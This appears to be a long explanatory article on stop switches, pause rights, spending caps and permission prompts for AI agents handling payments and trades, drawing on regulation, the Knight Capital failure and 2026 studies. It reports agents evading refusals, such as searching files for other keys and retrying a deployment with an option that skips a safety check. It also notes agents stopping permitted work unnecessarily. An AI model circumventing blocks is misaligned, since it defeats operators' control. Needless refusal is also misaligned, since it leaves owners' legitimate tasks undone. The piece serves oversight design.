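In August 2025, German banks halted direct debits from PayPal after flagging millions of them as suspicious. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* cites a newspaper's estimate that the payments exceeded €10 billion, though a banking source told Reuters only that they were worth between hundreds of millions and billions. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* attributes the halt to a failed fraud system and reports that online merchants had to wait for their money. The banks had reason to worry, but many of those merchants had presumably done nothing wrong.

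Anyone who can trigger a pause can also abuse it. A rival of the marketplace could learn which odd-looking orders set off the fraud alarm and place them deliberately. Even with Rule 4's limit of 60 minutes in any 24 hours, the rival could cost the marketplace and its sellers $3,000 a day, or more than $1 million a year. Without the limit, the rival could keep sellers from ever being paid.

A fraudster can exploit the limit by using up the 60 minutes with a false alarm in the morning and collecting the money in the afternoon, when the agent can no longer pause anything. Raising the limit would make the rival's attack worse, so it is better to keep sending alarms to an employee, who can hold payments after the agent's 60 minutes have run out.

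### What a pause right has to specify

Operators can model an agent's pause right on the one British law gives banks. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, as amended in 2024, a customer's payment must normally reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, but the sending bank may delay the payment if it suspects fraud.

| Part | UK bank | Marketplace agent |
|---|---|---|
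| Process | One payment order | One batch of payments to sellers |
| Evidence | Reasonable grounds, found by the end of the next business day, to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | An alarm from software that the agent can't edit |
| Purpose | To ask the payer or others whether the payment should go ahead | To have an employee examine the batch |
| Length | No longer than necessary, and at most until the end of the fourth business day | At most 60 minutes |
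| Frequency | The deadline runs from receipt of the order, so repeated delays can't extend it | 60 minutes in total in any 24 hours |
| Who is told | The payer, with reasons and any action needed, by the end of the next business day | The employee on duty at once, and the affected sellers |
| Expiry | The bank pays or refuses | The batch goes out unless an employee holds it |

*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains how banks should use this power. An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, because ordinary customers do unusual things. Reasonable grounds need a factual basis, which is more than speculation but less than knowledge. A bank that clears a payment on the second day must send it then rather than wait until the fourth. The delay doesn't give the bank any new grounds for refusing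 a payment.

Banks also have to cover interest and charges that the delay directly causes a customer, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. The marketplace could do the same for its sellers. If it bears none of the cost of pauses, it will allow too many.

Some firms warned the FCA that a merchant whose payment is delayed may assume the order has been cancelled and keep the goods, even though the money arrives days later. Telling people about the delay reduces this confusion, though a bank isn't legally required to tell them when doing so would be unlawful, for example because it would tip off a criminal. The marketplace can tell sellers that their payment is late and when to expect news, without describing the alarm.

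Rule 4 of the marketplace's policy could now read:

```
RULE 4   pause_settlement(batch, minutes)
  allow if   the bank's records show the batch can still be held
        and  the fraud alarm has gone off for this batch
        and  minutes > 0
        and  minutes + minutes paused in the last 24 hours <= 60
  at once    alert the employee on duty
             tell the affected sellers that payment is delayed
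             log the alarm, the amount and the start time
  resume early
             only if an employee decides to
  at expiry  send the batch, unless an employee has held it
```

The log should also record how long each pause lasted and whether the batch turned out to be fraudulent. The FCA expects banks to keep similar records. The marketplace could use these entries to replace the assumed 1% false-alarm rate with its own figure.

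If the agent can pause the process only after an alarm, a buyer can't talk it into a pause, but it also can't act on fraud that the alarm misses. The operator could let it pause for up to 15 minutes on its own suspicion. At $3,000 an hour, a 15-minute pause costs $750, which is worthwhile if the agent's suspicion is correct more than one time in 200 and an employee can reach a decision within the 15 minutes.

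The hardest part to get right is what happens when the pause expires. If payments resume automatically, a fraudulent batch will go out unless somebody checks it within the hour. If they stay paused until a person acts, a false alarm on Friday evening could leave sellers unpaid until Monday. When nobody has examined the batch, the probability of fraud is still 8.3% after an hour, and sending it has an expected loss of $12,400. Automatic release therefore makes sense only if somebody reliably answers the alert. An operator without night staff could have the software split the batch when the pause expires, paying sellers with a long record and holding payments to new accounts until morning.

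### Escrow

A pause works only if somebody suspects fraud in time. Under escrow, a third party holds the money from the start and releases it only when agreed conditions are met, such as delivery of the goods. If nobody checks those conditions, the third party keeps holding the money.

Escrow also delays honest payments. With the figures above, fraud costs the marketplace an average of $150 a batch if nobody intervenes. Pausing after alarms saves about $102 of this, after its own costs. Even if escrow stopped every fraud, it would do better than the pause only if it cost less than about $48 a batch. At $3,000 a batch, it would cost 20 times as much as the fraud. But a delay costs sellers much less when they can plan for it, so escrow suits trades in which people already expect to wait.

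Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which builds escrow into payments for work done by agents. It treats an agent's fee separately from any money the agent needs in order to do the job. For a slide deck, the customer risks only the fee, so escrow is enough. For a currency exchange, the customer's money has to leave before anyone can check the result, so the standard adds insurance. In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

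1. Andy's assistant and the agent offering the service sign an agreement that sets a $2 fee and the test for success.
2. The assistant puts the fee in escrow.
3. An underwriter, who takes on the risk for a price, offers to insure the $10 for $0.20 if the service agent deposits $1 as collateral.
4. The system releases the $10 once the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter have approved.
5. The service agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
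6. An evaluator checks the receipt. If the exchange succeeded, the service agent gets its fee and its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim for an insured loss, and the service agent may lose its collateral.

If the service agent refuses to deposit collateral, the job can go ahead only after Andy accepts the full risk, which the assistant can't do for him. As with the pause guardian, the riskier step needs a person. *RAILS* (2026), a separate proposal for clearing agents' transactions, lists the same possible outcomes for standards of this kind: the fee is released, the payment is refunded, the collateral is forfeited or the claim is paid.

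Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium equaled the expected loss, insurance cut users' average losses by 61%, but the underwriter went bankrupt. Doubling the premium kept the underwriter solvent, but the share of jobs with insurance fell from 45% to 13%, and insurance then cut average losses by only 24%. The failure rates are invented, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a real market. Everyone in the simulation also learns the true outcome of each job, so it doesn't test cases where the evaluator accepts a false receipt.

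## How an operator stops the agent

An agent's right to pause payments doesn't help when the agent is the one making mistakes. Suppose a faulty update to the marketplace's website records every question about delivery as a report of damage, and the agent starts refunding buyers whose parcels are only a day late. The operator needs a stop switch, a control that halts the agent without its cooperation. Owners in DX Terminal Pro had a simple version that let them pause their trading agents.

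### What a stop has to do

| Part of the stop | At the marketplace | If the operator leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Block new actions | The gateway refuses every call from the agent and its sub-agents | The agent keeps issuing refunds |
| Cancel pending actions | Software removes refunds that are waiting in a queue, for approval or for a retry | Refunds go out after the agent has stopped |
| Revoke credentials | The payment company disables the agent's key | Anyone with a copy of the key can bypass the gateway |
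| Preserve records | Software saves the log, the conversations and a list of what it switched off | Nobody can tell which refunds were wrong or what to restore |

The marketplace should block new actions before it cancels pending ones. Otherwise the agent may see its refunds fail and request them again.

An operator can't cancel a refund once the gateway has sent it. *Your Agent Needs an Allowance*, by shyanming, describes a design for agents that overspend. It lets work in progress finish and cancels what is queued, because interrupting a half-finished job wastes the money already spent on it. The gateway can likewise let sent refunds finish, cancel queued ones, and then check the payment company's records.

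Revoking a credential can take longer to work than blocking calls, because some services accept a token until it expires. A token that lasts a day can keep working for almost a day after the operator stops the agent. AgentCap's 30-second tokens would cut that delay to at most 30 seconds.

When the agent restarts, shyanming's design uses the saved list to restore only what the pause switched off, so a schedule that the customer had already turned off stays off. An account that hits its spending cap three times in three months no longer restarts automatically, and a person has to review it. The post explains the reasoning behind the design but reports no results, because the company, which runs AI agents for customers, had released the software only a week earlier.

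Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. If the agent priced a $60 lamp at $5, the website will keep selling lamps for $5 after the agent stops. The marketplace's switch should therefore also restore the last price a person confirmed.

### Where the switch sits

Typing "stop" into the conversation is only a soft limit, and the model has to read it before anything happens. Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that TradingAgents, a popular design for AI traders, took more than four minutes to make a decision even in its fastest setup, so an order to stop could wait that long. The gateway should instead check a stop flag, a stored yes-or-no value, before it forwards each call.

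The check also has to cover every route that can spend money. shyanming's company planned to put its spending check in a function that, according to its documents, all work passed through. When the engineers traced the code, they found that this function guarded seven routes, while about forty routes that could spend money ran through a different function. An operator can look for such gaps by setting the flag on a test system and attempting each kind of action.

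The pause flag shouldn't be in a cache, a fast temporary store that may lose its contents when it restarts. If the flag were lost, the agent would start again without anyone deciding that it should. shyanming's company keeps usage counters in a cache and the flag in a durable database. If the cache fails, customers can keep working, but any existing pause stays in effect.

That division suits a company that meters its customers' use of AI. It would be risky for the marketplace, because an agent that kept working while the refund counter was down would have no daily cap. Both the counter and the flag should fail closed, meaning the gateway refuses refunds when either is unreadable.

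If the gateway fails closed, every database fault stops refunds. The gateway could instead reuse the last "keep running" answer for up to 30 seconds. Brief faults would then not interrupt refunds, but a stop could take up to 30 seconds longer to reach the gateway. The operator can choose a different period for each action. Looking up an order during a ten-minute outage does little harm, so the gateway could allow lookups for longer than refunds.

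### How much an agent can lose before it stops

The operator can calculate the most an agent could pay out before the switch takes effect:

> loss before the stop ≤ cap per action × actions per minute × minutes to stop,
> or the remaining budget, if that is smaller

Suppose the agent can refund $200 at a time, makes 30 refunds a minute and takes five minutes to stop. Without a cap on total refunds, it can pay out $200 × 30 × 5 = $30,000 before it stops. The marketplace's cap of $2,000 in 24 hours limits the loss to $2,000.

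At that speed the agent reaches the $2,000 daily cap in 20 seconds, so a stop that takes five minutes saves none of the first day's money. The switch still prevents the agent from spending another $2,000 when the cap resets the next day. It also limits harm that the cap doesn't cover, such as bad prices or rude messages.

The formula works only if the system enforces both the rate and the cap. If the operator measured 30 refunds a minute with one copy of the agent and then ran 20 copies, the real rate could be 600 a minute. Refunds in progress when the switch takes effect also count towards the loss. The formula is little use when a single action does all the damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so no employee could have reached a switch in time.

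The time it takes to stop an agent includes the time it takes someone to notice the problem, which even a switch that works in one second does not shorten. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the consultant Sultan Meghji describes a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months because nobody is measuring them.

### Knight Capital

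On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute software fault. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was filled, but didn't retest Power Peg.

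In July 2012 Knight installed new software to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had the count that would have stopped it.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

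Knight had several chances to catch the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders once the account passed it. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in under a second.

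The screen employees were watching showed trades only after they happened, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started running on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router and that its engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If the engineers had disconnected the router first, the failed repair wouldn't have caused any new trades. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because it already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

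Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. An operator can make the same error after an agent's first accident by writing a rule that prevents only that exact accident.

### What the rules require of trading algorithms

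Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. This rule applies to brokers with direct access to US markets. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block

- orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and
- orders with a mistaken price or size, or that look like duplicates.

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's monitoring screen didn't meet the requirements for these controls because it couldn't block an order. An operator with only a dashboard likewise can't block an agent's actions.

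The rule also covers customers who direct their own trades through a broker, so it should apply to an AI agent's orders even if the agent's designer set no limits. The broker's limits may not protect the agent's owner, though, because a broker might let a customer risk $100,000 when the customer can afford to lose only $5,000.

Article 12 of RTS 6, a set of European Union rules on algorithmic trading, requires a form of stop switch called *kill functionality*. An investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. Without that information, a firm would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

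*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU securities regulator ESMA, addresses whether firms must connect their systems so that a single button cancels everything. Its answer refers to the ability to cancel any or all orders at once. In trading software, the kill switch can be a form with several filters. The page described in CQG's *Emergency Controls* lets a user cancel orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and then asks for confirmation. The filters leave unrelated orders in place, but choosing them takes time in an emergency.

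Article 12 covers cancelling unexecuted orders, which is only one part of a full stop. Cancellation doesn't reverse completed trades, and an algorithm that is still running can place new orders a moment later.

A fault that disables a firm's trading system may also disable its kill switch. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) therefore requires trading venues to have their own switch, which they can use when a member can't cancel its orders and asks for help. The marketplace could make a similar arrangement with its payment company, so that an employee can phone to have the agent's key disabled.

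### Trading agents without a switch

Wang and Saxena checked whether published designs for AI traders contain controls like these. They rated 15 designs on nine measures of robustness and security, using a framework called FARSIGHT. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and 12 of the 15 got no credit for fast reaction. Six got partial credit for containing losses, but none specified a limit that software would enforce automatically.

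Seven of the designs have published code, but none of it includes a loss limit or a cap on holdings that is enforced outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss was a figure the model wrote in its report. FinAgent's code included a stop-loss strategy that the program never ran. The QuantAgent paper described a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code contained neither.

An AI model did much of the code review, reading each release three times. It had seen the ratings based on the papers, which may have influenced its judgement. Ordinary text searches supported the important finding that none of the releases can send an order to a broker.

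Wang and Saxena conclude that the designs fall below the standard already set for conventional trading algorithms. This is a little harsh on research code, because the rules bind brokers and investment firms, and none of these agents can lose money until someone connects it to a broker. But if that person adds only the connection, the agent will trade without hard limits of its own.

### A fake headline and 400 agents

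Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade, to find out what harm the missing controls might cause. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each managed 300 shares in test cases, some of which included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of the cases with the report, and Luna sold in 77% of them. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

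Without the headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

The researchers then built a simulated market for one stock, worth $100, and filled it with agents that copied these decisions. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other simulated traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. The market faced one of three shocks:

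- the fake headline,
- a large seller, who would lower the price by 2.6% without any agents, or
- a crash about the size of the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour.

Two of the controls worked outside the model. An automatic freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after the price fell within one minute by more than three standard deviations of the price changes in a calm market. Hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full holding.

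The table shows the average deepest fall in price over 50 runs, with 400 agents unless stated.

| | Fake headline | Large seller | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna agents, no controls | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini agents, no controls | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| Hard limits only, any model | 3.6% | 2.6–3.3% | 9.2% |
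| Freeze only, any model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits, any model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Hard limits alone worked less well against the headline because agents sold as soon as they read it, before any of them had lost 3%. In 6% of those runs, the price still fell by at least 5%. The freeze took effect after the first sharp drop and blocked the sales that would have followed.

When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9% because they sold sooner into the fall. With the freeze and the hard limits in place, the crash stayed at 9.2%. An operator worried about reaction times should therefore work on the switch rather than a quicker model.

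### Why halting worked and selling didn't

Many investors use a stop-loss, an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Wang and Saxena tested one at the same 3% threshold, so an agent that reached it sold its shares instead of halting. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half.

The numbers in the simulation show how this happens. At the starting settings, every share sold lowers the price by $0.0004. If 25 agents sell 300 shares each at the same time, then

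> 25 × 300 × $0.0004 = $3

A 3% drop in the stock's price is enough to push other agents past their own selling thresholds. Their sales lower the price again, and each sale moves it further as the market becomes more volatile. A halted agent keeps its shares and sends no orders, so it can't trigger more sales. But the freeze didn't help because stop-loss orders bypassed it, and all 150 runs of the 2010-sized crash ended in collapse.

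Wang and Saxena tested whether halting traps investors in a falling stock, using true bad news that lowered the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents drove the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than people who held the stock. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

The simulation favours people who hold, because the stock has a fixed value and other traders always bring the price back towards it, whereas a real company can go bankrupt. A stop-loss may still be sensible for a single investor whose sales are too small to move the price. It becomes dangerous when many agents have similar thresholds, and an investor usually can't see how many do.

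The marketplace could likewise have its switch reclaim the day's refunds automatically, but this would also charge buyers whose lamps really had arrived broken. It is safer to halt the agent first and let a person decide which refunds to pursue.

### What the exchange's own pause missed

Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading after sharp price moves. The US version for individual stocks, Limit Up-Limit Down, keeps the price within a band around its recent average. For large stocks in the simulation, the band extended 5% above and below the average over the previous five minutes. If the price stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading paused for five minutes.

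With 200 or 400 agents, the fake headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose the price drops by $2 a minute, from $100 to $92. The five-minute average is then $96.80, and the lower edge of the band, 5% below that, is $91.96. The price has fallen 8% but is still above the edge.

The pause did trigger in the 2010-sized crash, about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still worse than the 9.2% fall without any agents. An exchange can pause every trader at once, which no single operator can do, but it sees only orders and prices. The operator also knows what its agent owns and how much it has lost.

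### False halts, and how far the results carry

A sensitive freeze also stops agents when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times, or 24 minutes at ten minutes per halt. With both controls on, the Gemini agents' hourly trading fell from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings, partly because they already held the maximum 300 shares and couldn't buy more.

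Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. The looser freeze and the hard limits together still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents. An operator can adjust any automatic stop in the same way, but should first measure false halts on ordinary days.

The crash depends on the agents acting at the same time. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. Real agents don't share a clock, so the standard setup probably overstates the danger for a given number of agents. It also takes more agents to crash a deeper market.

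Wang and Saxena partly checked their shortcut of copying measured decisions by having Luna make live decisions in the simulated market. 200 agents crashed it in nine of ten runs, the same as with copied decisions. This supports their model of the agents but not their model of the market. They also applied the controls to every agent in the main tests. An operator that freezes only its own agents will stop their sales, but other people's agents can still drive the price down.

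### What regulators said about AI agents in 2026

US bank regulators updated their guidance on the risks of computer models in April 2026. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC, which supervises national banks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management, and that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

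Other authorities have voiced concern but have not written rules. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also report that in June, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents.

Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance services to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals and reported in May that 72% were "least prepared for reporting or shutting down an AI incident". American Banker's headline turned this into 72% of banks lacking kill switches and failure reporting, and Wang and Saxena repeat a similar claim.

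The 72% combines two answers to one question. When asked where their bank was least prepared, about 38% of respondents chose reporting an AI failure to regulators and 34% chose protocols for a kill switch. A bank with a working switch could still consider it a weak point, and a bank without one could be even less prepared to report failures. The survey is therefore evidence that many bankers worry about stopping their AI, but it doesn't measure how many banks are unable to.

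### Keeping the business running after a stop

In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (2026), Duffus and May of Wolters Kluwer argue that a kill switch exists only on paper if managers won't use it for fear of halting the business. They want each high-risk system to have a named person who may stop it, a defined trigger for doing so and a tested way to continue the work without it. They also warn that a supplier often holds the power to stop the AI, so a bank's contract has to give the bank that power.

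Meghji tells American Banker that a bank should be able to slow a system down, restrict it or require human approval before stopping it completely. Switching off fraud checks with nothing to replace them, for example, would let fraudulent payments through. The milder steps suit a fault that someone understands, but when nobody knows the cause, as at Knight, trying them in order gives the fault more time to do damage.

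The marketplace's stop procedure could read:

```
STOP
  who may use it    any employee on duty
  automatic use     refunds in the last 10 minutes exceed $1,000
  at once           refuse all calls from the agent and its sub-agents
                    cancel queued refunds
                    restore the last confirmed prices
                    have the payment company disable the key
                    save the log and the list of what was switched off
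                    alert the named owner
  meanwhile         employees handle refunds, oldest complaint first
  restart           only the named owner, after recording the cause
                    restore only what the stop switched off
```

The employees who take over the refunds need their own access to the payment company, because the agent's key no longer works. They should practise the procedure at a quiet time and measure how long it takes. If the drill takes 12 minutes instead of the expected five, an agent with no daily cap could pay out $72,000 before it stops, instead of $30,000.

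## When permissions are too narrow

The marketplace's $200 refund limit will eventually block a refund that a buyer is due. Suppose a $450 sofa arrives with a broken frame. The buyer reports it, and the delivery company's photographs show the damage. The agent requests a full refund, but Rule 2 blocks it.

When permissions are too narrow, the agent lacks authority that its task needs. The immediate result is that the task is unfinished and the buyer doesn't have his money. If an employee pays him on Monday, he has still had to wait, and she has done work that the agent was supposed to take over. Narrow permissions can also leave an agent able to detect harm but unable to stop it. Without Rule 4, the marketplace agent would receive a fraud alarm but have no way to hold the payments, much as Compound had no way to switch off its faulty rewards. Another problem arises later if employees get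 tired of blocked refunds and raise the limit to $5,000 to stop the complaints.

### How often guards block legitimate work

A false denial is a refusal of an action that the agent should have been able to take. The false-denial rate is

> legitimate actions refused ÷ all legitimate actions attempted

A low rate of false denials adds up over many calls, as breaches of a soft limit do. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 33% chance of at least one false denial, assuming the mistakes are independent.

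The damage from a blocked call depends on whether the agent can recover. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under attack, a guard called PG-Checklist never approved a legitimate call in 101 harmless episodes (8.1% of the total). The agent failed in 100 of them. Another guard, Tool-Guard, intervened in 2.6% of harmless episodes but never permanently blocked an authorised call. Of all the episodes in which Tool-Guard blocked something, 91.7% still ended safely.

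Agents may also give up too soon. For *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers examined 300 runs of a coding agent and found that the guard improved safety in 129. But 55 runs lost harmless work, including 29 of the 129, and the main remaining problem was that agents abandoned work they could still have done. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that act in physical settings and found that task completion was closely tied to the false-denial rate, the share of safe instructions a guard wrongly stops. The agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard, 50.7% when the false-denial rate was 18.1%, and 45.2% when it was 26.8%.

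*StepGuard* (2026) sorted 307 false denials and found that 43.6% were ordinary uses of sensitive tools. In another 25.7%, the agent met something suspicious and handled it safely. A guard at the marketplace would make the second mistake if it blocked a $60 refund because the buyer had pasted a scam email into his complaint, even though the agent had ignored it.

Narrow permissions don't have to hurt performance if they fit the task. In the 720 episodes of *OverAct* (2026), giving agents an exact list of the tools they needed cut unnecessary access without lowering task completion. However, the benchmark's designers knew the right list in advance, and an operator usually doesn't. *SkillGuard* (2026) generated its lists and refused everything else, and task success fell by 6.5%. The drop occurred with OpenAI's Codex, while success with Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code didn't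 change. The system could block a legitimate step if a list left out a permission the task needed.

### The price of a token cap

Budgets can also be too narrow. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair short faulty programs. After each attempt, the agent learned only how many hidden tests its program had passed. In the main experiment, the researchers ran 136 tasks four times under each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts.

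| Cap enforced? | Sentence added to the instructions | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | States the budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | Unrelated to the budget | 60.7% | 992 |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Without any added sentence, the cap made each solution about twelve times cheaper and lowered the share solved by 20 percentage points. The average cost hides what the lost solutions would have cost. An uncapped run used about 9,460 more tokens than a capped one, so

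> cost of each extra solution = 9,460 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 47,000 tokens

At $10 per million tokens, 47,000 tokens cost 47 cents. The cap costs more than it saves if a programmer has to spend half an hour on the fault instead, but it may be sensible if nobody needs the repair urgently.

Telling the agent its budget helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentence, which described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations, raised the share of tasks solved by 7.2 points compared with adding nothing. The budget sentence raised it by 4.4 points, and the 2.8-point difference could be due to chance. Without the unrelated sentence as a comparison, the researchers would have credited the 4.4-point gain to the budget information. A running countdown also did no better than an unrelated line of text.

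The results come from small open models and short programs. On a separate set of 18 tasks, the agent solved 63.0% with a budget for one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. A weaker model solved 11.1% without a cap and none with a cap. The marketplace should still tell its agent the refund limit, because an agent can compare $450 with $200 even though it can't easily count its own tokens.

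### What an agent does after a refusal

An agent that meets a refusal can stop, ask for permission, try again or look for another route. Any of these can be right.

Stopping is safe but sometimes unnecessary. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. Some Claude Code agents stopped even when their instructions said the server's owner had authorised the check, because they gave the notice more weight. Stopping is a good response if the authorisation is forged, but if it is real, the owner doesn't find out how much disk space is free.

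Retrying makes sense after a temporary error but does nothing against a fixed limit, though agents may try anyway. In 70 runs in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), agents that had read malicious text on a web page sent 103 requests for access, and the service rejected every one.

When an agent is blocked, looking for another route carries the most risk because, as *AuthorityLens* (2026) points out, a rejection blocks only the action the agent submitted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met an authentication error and searched through files for other keys, as the PocketOS agent did after its credential mismatch. Another agent retried a deployment that had failed a safety check, using an option that skipped the check. Yang and colleagues similarly saw agents drift towards powerful tools after ordinary ones failed.

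The agent could offer the sofa's buyer a replacement frame, which would solve the problem within the limit. It could also defeat the limit's purpose by combining a $200 refund with $250 of store credit. A shared daily budget for refunds and credits wouldn't necessarily stop this, because the day's total might still be under budget. The operator also needs a combined limit for each order.

The marketplace should explain its refusals so that the agent can tell the buyer what to do next. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) also recommends explanations because a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, though it lists as an open question whether models retry refused actions in another form. It recommends naming the person or rule behind the refusal, stating that the action didn't happen and, for hard rules, forbidding workarounds. *KAIJU* (2026) instead returns only a generic error so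 that the agent can't learn where the limits are.

An operator can limit retries however the block message is worded. When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and a request to find a safer path without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the run ends if nobody is there.

The agent also needs somewhere to go with a good reason. *AC4A* (2026) lets an operator choose whether an agent that lacks a permission asks the user, skips the action, has a model draft the missing permission for the user to approve, or gets it automatically. Automatic granting makes the refusal a formality, and an attacker who controls the agent's reading could obtain permissions that way. The marketplace's gateway could reply:

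```
REFUSED by RULE 2. No money has been sent.
Reason:    refunds on one order may not exceed $200 in total.
Do not     split the refund or make up the difference in credit.
You may    ask an employee to approve $450 for this order.
```

### Approval by habit

An approval is a person's decision to allow one proposed action before it runs. It lets an operator keep permissions narrow without abandoning the tasks those permissions don't cover, but it works only if the person pays attention.

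Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 commands in 100 are safe, a careful reviewer approves 97. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, but people may want to change a plan for many reasons besides danger.

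A better test is whether people notice a bad request. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is strong evidence that repetition matters. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The study's publisher was also promoting an automatic alternative.

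Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved users who had approved everything automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. An operator shouldn't treat them as evidence that people trust the agent with more.

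### What the person sees

A user can also read a permission prompt carefully and still miss a problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent instead builds a file from the raw invoices and asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem from the prompt.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

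| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

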